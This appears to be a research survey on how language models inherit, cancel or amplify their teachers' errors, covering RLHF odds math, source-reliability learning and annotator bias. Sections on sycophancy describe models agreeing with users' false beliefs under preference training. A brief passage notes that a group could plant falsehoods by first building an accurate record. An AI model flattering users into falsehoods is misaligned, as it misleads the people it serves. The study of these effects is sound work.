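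The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that 1000-rated players resemble 1500-rated players with random slips added, whereas 1500-rated players are not just careless versions of 2000-rated ones. In support, they found that moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher rating caps. But variety of moves measures independent error only indirectly, since players can choose many different moves and all miss the same good one. Three models are also too few to rule out other explanations. The researchers say that their results concern the removal of errors and give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

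### When the majority is wrong but the experts write more

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later tested the idea with facts instead of chess. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, so no model could already know them. They then created simulated experts who each held a mix of correct and false facts, and trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on paragraphs from those experts. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 percent of the facts, the model answered over 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

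When a question has many possible wrong answers, a group of experts can vote for the correct one even if each expert is wrong far more often than right. The correct answer only needs more votes than any single wrong answer. If 20 percent of people say Australia's capital is Canberra and the other 80 percent split evenly among 40 other cities, each of those cities gets 2 percent and Canberra wins. Condorcet's theorem, under which such a group would usually choose wrongly, applies to questions with only two possible answers.

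Abreu and colleagues accept that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconception, and look for conditions under which a model could still learn the truth. Their answer is that experts must write more than others about what they know. Suppose 10 geographers know that Canberra is the capital and 90 other people believe it is Sydney. If each writes one sentence on the matter, Sydney wins by 90 to 10. If each geographer writes 20 sentences, Canberra wins by 200 to 90. For two experts A and B, they give a condition that must hold if the model is to beat both:

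E[(r_A − r_B) · (g_A − g_B)] > 0

For a given question, r_A and r_B are the experts' expected scores, and g_A and g_B are the probabilities that text about it comes from A or B. E is the average over test questions. The formula requires that, on the whole, the expert who knows more about a question also supplies more of the text about it.

In an experiment by Abreu and colleagues, experts who each knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts produced a model with almost perfect accuracy, provided that there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own subjects. As the researchers describe the procedure, though, each expert has separate false beliefs, so the experiment doesn't include a misconception that many experts share. The public web only partly meets the condition that people keep mostly to their own subjects. Specialists write a great deal about their fields, but many people also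 enjoy repeating popular myths.

A model can also answer some questions that none of the experts it learned from could, by combining facts from different experts, though this worked less well. A larger model with a billion parameters got 34 percent of such questions right, compared with 20 percent for a simple shortcut. It got over 60 percent right when it wrote out the intermediate step. The experts in this test made no errors, so the test doesn't show how errors cancel out.

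### Does training favour the truth when the votes are equal?

If half of the training text gives the right answer and half gives wrong ones, correct answers have no majority. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, asked whether training still shifts probability toward correct answers, and whether the kind of error matters.

The main experiment used 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a false one. In one version the errors were random, so a step that should give 2x + 15 might give 2x + 11. In the other, the false solutions to all problems of a given type used the same wrong rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on each version, at four sizes from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters.

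Measuring a preference turned out to be difficult. Researchers usually compare the correct answer with one wrong answer and note which is more probable. Suppose a model gives half of its probability to the correct answer and spreads the other half over ten possible errors. The correct answer then beats any one error by 0.5 to 0.05, although truth and falsehood have equal totals. To avoid this, Krestnikov listed every false solution that the error generator could produce and calculated:

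share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over all listed false solutions)

A model that only reproduces how often it saw each solution scores exactly 50 percent. The table below gives the average share for the main set of problems and a second set, in which each problem came with either a correct or a false solution.

| Parameters | Random errors, main set | Random errors, second set | One false rule, main set | One false rule, second set |
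|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 45.8% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 48.8% | 50.1% |

The largest of these models showed a real but modest preference for correct solutions over random errors. It gave correct solutions 59.0 percent of the time, about 9 points more than their frequency would justify. The usual comparison with a single wrong answer would have raised that figure to 77.6 percent, and the correct solution came out ahead in 87.4 percent of such comparisons.

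Small models spread probability over answers that never appeared in training, and the measure counts all of that against the truth, so their low figures on the main set don't mean that they favour falsehood. In a related test with no false solutions, where a perfect score would be 100 percent, an 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7 percent and a 3.5-million-parameter one only 64.1 percent. This effect could hide a slight preference for the truth in the smaller models.

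Against the single false rule, models of every size showed no preference for the truth. The shares fell below 50 percent mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to receive more probability. Among main-set solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7 and 49.3 percent. The contrast also held on unseen problems in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, where the shares were 54.5 to 56.8 percent against random errors and 49.3 to 50.7 percent against one false rule.

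When the models wrote out their own solutions, the difference was larger. At 86 million parameters, those trained with random errors solved 52.8 percent of problems, and those trained with the false rule solved 35.5 percent. The voting effect again explains part of this gap, because scattered errors leave the correct answer as the single most probable one even if its total probability has not grown.

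The proportion of false text also matters. The smallest model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs when solutions from the false rule made up 60 percent of the text, and in 90 percent of pairs when they made up 80 percent. Random errors did less harm, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct one a share of 36.1 percent, compared with the 20 percent that frequency alone would give.

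### What makes a false rule hard to filter

The paper's title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov has largely withdrawn. He had proposed that a compact set of true rules takes less information to store than thousands of unrelated errors, so a model under pressure to compress its data might favour the truth. The first version of the paper supported this with an experiment in which replacing one false rule with two raised the correct solution's success rate in pairwise comparisons from 47 to 79 percent. But the share, measured on the same models, stayed at about 48 percent, so the increase came from splitting the false side's votes. Making the false rule progressively longer, so that it took more information to store, did not raise the share either.

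Predictability fits the results better. In another experiment, the false answer was the right product plus an amount from a fixed table of ten entries. When the last digit of a visible number determined the entry, the model could learn the pattern, and the correct answer's share fell to about 43 or 44 percent in models with at least 418 million parameters. When the choice was random or too complex to learn, the share stayed above 50 percent. Krestnikov cannot tell whether the fall reflects a pull toward the false system or just lower confidence in the right answer. When the correct answer was compared directly with the false answer that the pattern selected, it still had a share of about 65 percent at 474 million parameters.

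One exception to the finding about consistent rules was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and left every later step correct. This error survived training less well than the others, and the correct share was 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters. Why this rule behaved differently is unknown, so "consistent" is not yet a precise description of the errors that survive training.

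There is less evidence outside mathematics. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models of up to 86 million parameters preferred the original in only 46 to 49 percent of pairs. The corresponding test with random replacements has no usable baseline because there are too many possible false paragraphs to list. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and go through further training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that post-training reduces some of the errors that base models copy from their text, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

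### Learning which sources to rely on

A vote counts every teacher equally, but a model might do better by giving more weight to good sources. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) found in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that models can learn to do this through ordinary training, without anyone designing them to.

They further trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages on material about famous people under made-up aliases. Short definitions linked each alias to a name, for instance that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings that meant nothing to the model at the start.

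In the first stage, the model also saw questions and answers about the aliases. When a definition had the reliable tag, the answers fitted the named person, for example by saying that xyz was a queen. When a definition had the unreliable tag, the answers contradicted it, so if "abc" was defined as Socrates, the answers described somebody else. The second stage contained only new definitions, some with each tag, so nothing in it showed which were true. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had the reliable tag, so it had learned more from the source that had matched the answers before. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions with different random tags and aliases.

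The effect grew as the tag predicted accuracy more reliably and vanished when the tag did not predict it at all. It first became noticeable at one billion parameters and increased with model size. The first stage may change the model so that learning a reliably tagged definition also moves its answers to related questions toward the correct ones. The researchers measured such an alignment but could not establish that it caused the effect.

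However, when Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly who an alias stood for, definitions with a brand-new third tag worked better than those with the reliable one. On that test, the model seems to have discounted the bad source more than it favoured the good one. They could not explain this result, and they note that all their data were artificial.

### What it would take to protect a model from bad teachers

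Learning to rely on good sources protects a model only if the training data identifies who is speaking. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge sources, observes that pretraining text usually arrives without source labels, so a model has to tell sources apart mainly by style. A careless writer can imitate the style of an encyclopedia. Similarly, the usual formula for a reward model scores a question and an answer with no term for the annotator, although developers can weight annotators statistically before training.

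Adding labels to training data is feasible. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) mixed useful data with seven times as much junk, which sharply reduced how much the model learned. Adding a special marker to the useful data, much like putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, recovered much of the loss. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with each page's web address included matched one trained on 100 billion tokens without the addresses, while labels for quality or topic had no noticeable effect. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that quality scores also help if they are detailed enough.

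These experiments measured how fast or how much a model learned, not whether it rejected falsehoods. In *Physics of Language Models*, the useful data stood out because it repeated the same facts often, but popular myths are also repeated often. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) leaves open whether a model trained with source labels learns to prioritise good sources or uses the labels to group similar documents. Topic labels generated by another model worked about as well as web addresses, which suggests that grouping may explain much of the benefit.

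The data must also contain independent evidence of who is right. Krasheninnikov's model could identify the unreliable tag because other text contradicted it. If most of the text repeats a misconception, a source that repeats it will look more reliable than one that corrects it. The researchers warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model this way. A model can also give more weight to the source of a claim than to the evidence about it. When the tags were right 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. A group that planned to teach a falsehood could therefore build a record of accurate statements first.

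A source with a good record can also become unreliable. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) trained small networks to use hints of known reliability, then changed how reliable the hints were. Without other examples, the networks kept weighting the hints by how reliable they had been in training. A language model could make the same mistake with a respected website that changes hands.

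Current models are not good at judging sources, even when the prompt names them. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) showed models claims from named sources and measured how far they changed their answers. The size of the change had a correlation of only 0.03 with the source's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, and newer and larger models did no better on this measure. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), showing the same social-media user's claim twice could disrupt a model's preference for a government register, and telling the model to consider credibility only partly fixed this. Both studies tested how models use text in a prompt, which may differ from what they absorb in training.

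Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that models trained on documents that flag a claim as false can come to treat the claim as true. According to *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, this happened even when the documents were presented as coming from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. In a small, informal follow-up, LessWrong forum user gabeorosan had more success with labels that resemble ordinary writing. Naming a known fiction author, or quoting a credible expert who rejects the claim, reduced how far the model adopted it.

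## How reward training turns a majority's mistake into the model's answer

A model that imitates its teachers repeats a mistake about as often as they make it. Reward training can make the mistake far more common. If 60 percent of comparisons favour Sydney as the capital of Australia, RLHF can produce a model that answers Sydney more than 90 percent of the time, even if the model answered Canberra 80 percent of the time before this training.

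### The odds calculation

Suppose a model can give only two answers, Sydney and Canberra, and a share p of the comparisons between them favours Sydney. The Bradley-Terry formula sets p equal to σ(r(Sydney) − r(Canberra)). Solving for the difference gives the reward gap:

r(Sydney) − r(Canberra) = ln(p/(1 − p))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and p/(1 − p) is the odds that a comparison favours Sydney. At p = 0.6 the odds are 1.5 and the gap is about 0.41. At p = 0.5 the gap is zero, and below that it is negative, so Canberra has the higher reward.

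After training, each answer's probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(β · r). Dividing Sydney's probability by Canberra's gives the new odds of the false answer:

new odds = old odds × (p/(1 − p))^β

If the starting model answers Sydney 20 percent of the time, the old odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. When 60 percent of comparisons favour Sydney (p = 0.6) and β = 1, the new odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, or a rate of about 27 percent. With β = 10, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the rate rises to about 94 percent. If only 40 percent of comparisons favour Sydney, β = 10 reduces the rate to about 0.4 percent.

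| Comparisons favouring Sydney | Sydney rate at β = 1 | at β = 3 | at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 7% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 51% | 21% | 22% | 27% |
| 60% | 27% | 46% | 94% |

Increasing the optimisation strength works much like lowering the sampling temperature. If the starting model assigns two answers equal probability, training at strength β gives the same result as sampling from the teachers' votes at temperature 1/β. At β = 1 the model reproduces the split in their votes, and as β rises further it produces the majority's answer more often.

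*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case. If developers drop the penalty for departing from the starting model, making β unlimited, a majority of 51 percent is enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time. The paper's experiments used penalty weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which correspond to β = 1, 2 and 10 here, so the right-hand column of the table is within the range researchers use.

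The result depends on the starting model as well as the teachers. If the model initially answers Sydney 99 percent of the time and 60 percent of comparisons correctly favour Canberra, training at β = 10 still leaves Sydney at about 63 percent. Xiao and colleagues found that starting models are often this lopsided. When they drew two random responses to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B, one was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect differences in length are responsible, since a text's probability shrinks with every added word. However, this imbalance doesn't show how confident a model is about a fact, because two long texts can both say Canberra.

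The training objective causes this amplification, and other objectives have different effects. Xiao and colleagues propose one whose optimum matches the reward model's preferences. A model that reached that optimum would answer Sydney 60 percent of the time, so it would give the majority's wrong answer less often, but the mistake would not be corrected.

### Random flips shrink the gap, and shared errors can reverse it

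Suppose 40 percent of comparisons would favour Sydney if every annotator recorded what they meant, but annotators click the wrong button in a fraction ε of cases, whichever answer they prefer. The recorded share is then:

p′ = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

This rearranges to:

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

When ε is below one half, random flips move the recorded share p′ toward one half but never past it, so the reward gap shrinks but keeps its sign. With ε = 0.2, the share favouring Sydney rises from 40 to 44 percent, and training at β = 10 lowers the probability of the false answer to 2.2 percent rather than 0.4 percent. With ε = 0.4, it falls only to about 10 percent.

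Random misclicks also weaken the effect of a majority's misconception on the model. If 60 percent of annotators believe Australia's capital is Sydney, and a fifth of all clicks record the opposite of what the annotator meant, Sydney's recorded share falls to 56 percent. The trained model then answers Sydney 74 percent of the time instead of 94 percent.

A developer could try to make up for flips by raising β, but no single increase would restore the gap on every question, because flips remove a larger share of it where the lesson is clearer. A flip rate of 20 percent removes about 41 percent of the gap when p is 0.4 and 59 percent when p is 0.05.

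Errors in one direction are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose again that 40 percent of comparisons would favour Sydney, but a fifth of the annotators who would otherwise choose Canberra switch because the Sydney answer reads better, and nobody switches the other way. The share favouring Sydney rises to 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52, so the majority now favours the false answer. These switches change only 12 percent of labels but do more harm than the random flips in the earlier example, which changed 20 percent.

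Some one-sided habits do no such damage. An annotator who tends to click the first answer favours Sydney and Canberra equally if their order is random. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that when the error rate depends on which answer came first, randomly swapping their order makes the errors equivalent to symmetric flips. The paper's guarantee for one family of training objectives holds for any flip rate below one half.

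Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extend the result from a single pair of answers to many features at once. Simulated annotators judged answers by a weighted sum of 10 or 50 numerical features, and the researchers reversed up to 40 percent of the labels at random. When the features followed a bell curve, the reversed labels did not bias the direction of the weights DPO learned, which determines how the model ranks any two answers. Methods designed to resist noise could improve only the size of the weights and how well the predicted probabilities matched the real ones.

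Real reward models also tolerate flipped labels fairly well. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reversed labels in several preference datasets and found that performance held up over a range of noise rates. To explain this, the paper examined the reward model's confidence, the probability it gives to the chosen answer. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher reward, so it can stay the same while the gap between the two rewards shrinks.

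Training can also enlarge a small shared shift in raters' preferences. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example of raters under strain, the share favouring the comforting answer rose only from 50 to 53 percent. At β = 10, that shift would make a model give the comforting answer 77 percent of the time instead of 50.

### What the calculation leaves out

The odds formula assumes an unlimited number of comparisons. With few labels, random flips can reverse the gap. If five annotators are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is wrong 32 percent of the time, and a 20 percent chance of flipping each label raises that to 39 percent.

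It also assumes that the reward model fits the comparisons for each question exactly. Real reward models have limited capacity and use the same parameters for every question, so annotators' comparisons about one capital can affect the rewards for another. This could correct annotators' mistake on one question, or spread it to questions they never judged.

The formula gives the ideal result of training, but practical algorithms only approach it, and developers may stop early. A model in training can also find new answers whose flaws a judge misses, whereas the formula only reweights answers that the starting model already gives. So the percentages are best read as a guide to the direction and rough size of the effect.

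### From two answers to many

Real models can agree or disagree with a user in countless ways, and the rewards for those answers vary. Shapira and colleagues work out what happens in that case. Suppose a user writes, "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney, but I'm not sure." Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that doesn't. The researchers prove that, at the ideal optimum:

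change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(β · r)) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers. It is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights exp(β · r) than the others. Z is the average weight, which is always positive, so it affects the size of the change but not its direction. The rate of agreement therefore rises exactly when the covariance is positive, wherever the reward came from.

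Because A is either 0 or 1, the formula can be written in a more concrete form. Let s be the starting model's rate of agreement, m₁ the average weight of its agreeing answers and m₀ the average weight of the rest:

change in the rate of agreement = s(1 − s)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

In the earlier example, p = 0.6, β = 10 and s = 0.2. Setting Canberra's reward to zero makes m₀ 1 and m₁ about 58. The formula then gives a rise of about 74 percentage points, from 20 to 94 percent, as before.

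The factor s(1 − s) is largest when the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same one. At β = 1 and p = 0.6, a model that starts out answering Sydney 50 percent of the time rises by 10 points, and one that starts at 1 percent rises by half a point. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a starting model's confidence in its own knowledge effectively eliminates the amplification. That is true of mild training, but at β = 10 the model that started at 1 percent would reach 37 percent, because the difference in weights grows large enough to outweigh the small s(1 − s).

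When β is small, exp(β · r) is close to 1 + β · r, so agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these two averages the mean reward gap.

Training can make the model agree more often at a low β but less often at a high β, because strong optimisation favours the few answers with the highest rewards. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 90 percent of correcting answers have a reward of 0 and the other 10 percent are excellent and have a reward of 3. Correcting answers then have a lower average reward, 0.3. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, training at β = 0.5 raises that rate to 55 percent, but training at β = 2 lowers it to 15 percent. If a few flattering answers were exceptionally appealing, a high β could instead increase agreement.

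### Why a majority on most pairs is not enough

Shapira and colleagues next ask which patterns in the annotators' choices produce a positive mean reward gap. They consider only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, and define the average log-odds:

B = average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over mixed pairs

P is the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators correctly, B equals the mean reward gap, so agreeing answers get a higher reward on average exactly when B is positive.

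Annotators can prefer agreement in most pairs and still produce a negative B, because the logarithm weights lopsided defeats heavily. Suppose 90 percent of agreeing answers beat a correction 60 percent of the time, and the other 10 percent are absurd and lose 99 percent of the time. Agreement wins 54 percent of all mixed comparisons, but B is 0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595), or about −0.09, because the absurd answers lower the average reward for agreement.

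This protects the model only if training is very gentle. In the same example, the rate of agreement falls when β is below about 0.1 and rises when β is higher. As β increases, the absurd answers soon become too rare to matter, and the moderately popular ones dominate. A model that starts out agreeing 20 percent of the time reaches 25 percent at β = 1 and 93 percent at β = 10. The result is therefore a reason not to predict average rewards from a count of votes, but it gives no reassurance about strong optimisation.

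The Bradley-Terry model may also fail to describe the annotators. It requires log-odds to add up: how often answer a beats c, together with how often c beats d, fixes how often a beats d. People's choices need not follow that rule. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.316 but the fitted reward gap is −0.066. They also prove a lower limit:

mean reward gap ≥ B − ε/(δ(1 − δ))

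In this formula, ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the choices on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and the average error is 2 percentage points, a B above about 0.22 guarantees that the average reward favours agreement.

### Tests with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real rewards favour agreement by adding pressure from a user to questions from existing factual tests. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In others the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers from a model instructed to support the user and 64 from the same model instructed to put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with open reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, trained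 on human comparisons.

Agreeing answers had a higher average reward than corrections on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so these reward models had not learned a general rule that agreement is good.

The figure probably includes some preferences for style. An instruction to support the user may produce warmer or more assertive text, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also have no wrong answer to endorse, such as "What is your favorite color?", where the user suggests blue.

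The researchers then tested whether the reward gap predicts behaviour. They used best-of-N selection, in which a program draws N answers from a model and returns the one with the highest reward. A larger N means stronger optimisation. When there are only two possible answers, the size of the reward gap doesn't affect the result, only which answer has the higher reward. If a model answers Sydney 20 percent of the time and Sydney has the higher reward, the program returns Sydney unless all N answers are Canberra. The probability of returning Sydney is therefore 1 − 0.8^N, or 97 percent at N = 16, whether the annotators' majority for Sydney was 51 or 90 percent.

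As predicted, the selected answers agreed with the user more often as N grew on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts. These answers came from a different model than the original 128 did, so the measured gap also held for new text. That model also agreed with users more often after RLHF than before.

However, the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so a match in direction was likely. The experiment supports the claim that a biased reward leads to a biased model, but it doesn't test whether biased annotators lead to a biased reward, because the researchers did not measure the annotators' preferences.

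### Do annotators prefer agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence that annotators favour answers that match the user's beliefs. The study examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a statistical model used those features to predict which answer the annotator had chosen, with 71.3 percent accuracy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Other things being equal, annotators also favoured truthful answers.

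Sharma and colleagues then tested 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. This comparison was uneven because the correction gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher in 45 percent of cases.

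The researchers also showed each pair of answers to five crowdworkers, who could not look anything up. The workers mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so wanting to hear their own view confirmed can't fully explain their mistakes. Some may have shared the misconception or found the false answer convincing.

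Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N selection reduced two kinds, while two kinds increased during reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues inferred that earlier training had probably contributed to it.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Annotators may therefore like a gentle tone without wanting the model to accept a false premise.

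In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated justified from unjustified agreement in three human preference datasets. A language model graded how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim and judged whether the claim was valid. The preferences in HH-RLHF come from crowdworkers, those in Chatbot Arena from ordinary users' votes, and those in Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. The margins below are the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

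| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is for agreement with valid claims. In HH-RLHF, the margin is over four times as large for valid factual claims as for invalid moral ones. The pattern is worse in Chatbot Arena, where invalid moral claims have the largest margin in the table.

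The overall margins look small partly because the two answers in many pairs were equally agreeable. When one answer in an HH-RLHF pair was more agreeable, it was preferred about 59 percent of the time. A majority of that size could have a large effect under strong optimisation if a reward model learned a general preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that even justified agreement could teach a model this preference, but they examined the labels without training models on them.

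Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why annotators might favour agreement. An annotator may like a supportive answer even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the misconception and choose the answer that confirms it. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions. The researchers conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings by independent annotators.

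The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, fits that conjecture. But the three datasets also differ in their questions, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers. And the overall margin is slightly higher in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers only played the part of the user, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues. A proper test would have both the people who asked the questions and independent annotators judge the same pairs of answers.

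### Sycophancy that does not come from annotators

Even where annotators do favour agreement, a model's sycophancy may have other causes. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, at each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Before preference training, the models' scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were afterwards. Training the models to imitate demonstrations produced the largest increases on the test of social sycophancy, such as excessive validation.

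These results show that preference training need not be the main source of sycophancy, but they are weak evidence about human annotators. The models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Many of the demonstrations they were trained on came from larger models that had themselves had preference training, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace its influence.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked OLMo 3 factual questions that it answered correctly, then had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time before DPO and 32 percent afterwards. Yang and colleagues had measured a rise of only 3.3 points for the same stage of the same model, using a different test of whether models give in to objections, so the size of the effect depends heavily on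 the test.

Blank and colleagues checked whether the preference data favoured agreement, using the measure defined by Shapira and colleagues, and found that it did not. Of the chosen answers, 5.9 percent agreed with the user's stance, compared with 6.4 percent of the rejected ones. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6 percent of the time.

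The cause appears to be which models wrote the answers. In half of the data, every chosen answer came from a large model and every rejected one from a small model, and no one judged the individual pairs. The large model gave in to users' objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, and the model in training learned this tendency from answers on unrelated subjects. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6 percent.

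The covariance formula still applies to this case, but it can't explain why agreement became more common. DPO's implicit reward is the shift in the model's own probabilities, so whenever DPO makes agreement more common, the covariance is positive by definition. A rise in sycophancy after preference training therefore doesn't by itself show that the people or programs choosing between answers favoured agreement.

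## When the teachers are unrepresentative rather than wrong

Annotators who answer honestly and get every fact right can still skew a model if they differ as a group from the people who will use it. Many questions have several true answers, and the most useful one depends on who is asking. A reward model is usually given the question and the answer but not who judged them, so it merges all the annotators' preferences into a single score.

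### How one reward merges different people

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but never reaches the reward model. In its hypothetical example, a chatbot advises American students on university admissions and learns from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for university, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but deprives low-income students of advice they depend on.

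The researchers prove that a reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory:

BC(a) = average of P(a preferred to b) over the other answers b

P(a preferred to b) is the share of raters who choose answer a over answer b. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any answer any score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting rewards make each answer's predicted average win rate match its recorded one. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted average win rate, so the rewards rank the answers in the same order as the Borda counts.

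Suppose a student asks how to pay for university, and 60 percent of the raters come from low-income families. The table shows how much three accurate answers benefit each group, on an arbitrary scale. Each rater prefers whichever answer benefits them more.

| Answer | Benefit to low-income raters (60%) | Benefit to high-income raters (40%) | Average benefit | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pell Grant | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
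| Merit scholarships | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Savings plans | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 20% |

The Pell Grant answer beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. The scholarship answer beats the Pell Grant only 40 percent of the time, but everyone prefers it to savings plans, so its average win rate is 70 percent. The reward model therefore ranks scholarships first, even though the Pell Grant has the highest average benefit and wins a direct vote against either alternative. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these figures gives scholarships a reward about 0.31 higher than the Pell Grant's. If the language model starts out equally likely to give each answer, training at β = 10 makes it recommend scholarships about 95 percent of the time.

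The result depends on the share of low-income raters in the pool. With these benefits, the Pell Grant has the highest average benefit once they exceed one-third of the pool, wins a direct vote once they exceed half, and has the highest Borda count only once they exceed two-thirds.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a click doesn't record how much the choice matters. If the Pell Grant were worth only 4.5 to low-income raters, they would make the same choices, but scholarships would have the highest average benefit. The Borda count and the average benefit rank answers the same way if people's disagreements vary randomly in the same way for every answer. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help low-income students here, but it could let a small group with extreme views dominate.

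Ranking by Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the low-income raters claimed to prefer savings plans to scholarships, the Borda count for scholarships would fall to 40 percent and the Pell Grant would come first.

### An experiment that changes the teachers

To isolate the teachers' influence, researchers have to change only who gives the feedback. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The answers came from a shared pool of 1,761 question-answer pairs. They then used DPO to train separate models on the ratings of liberals and conservatives, women and men, and White and Black participants, with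 equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each pair. They repeated this with seven starting models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

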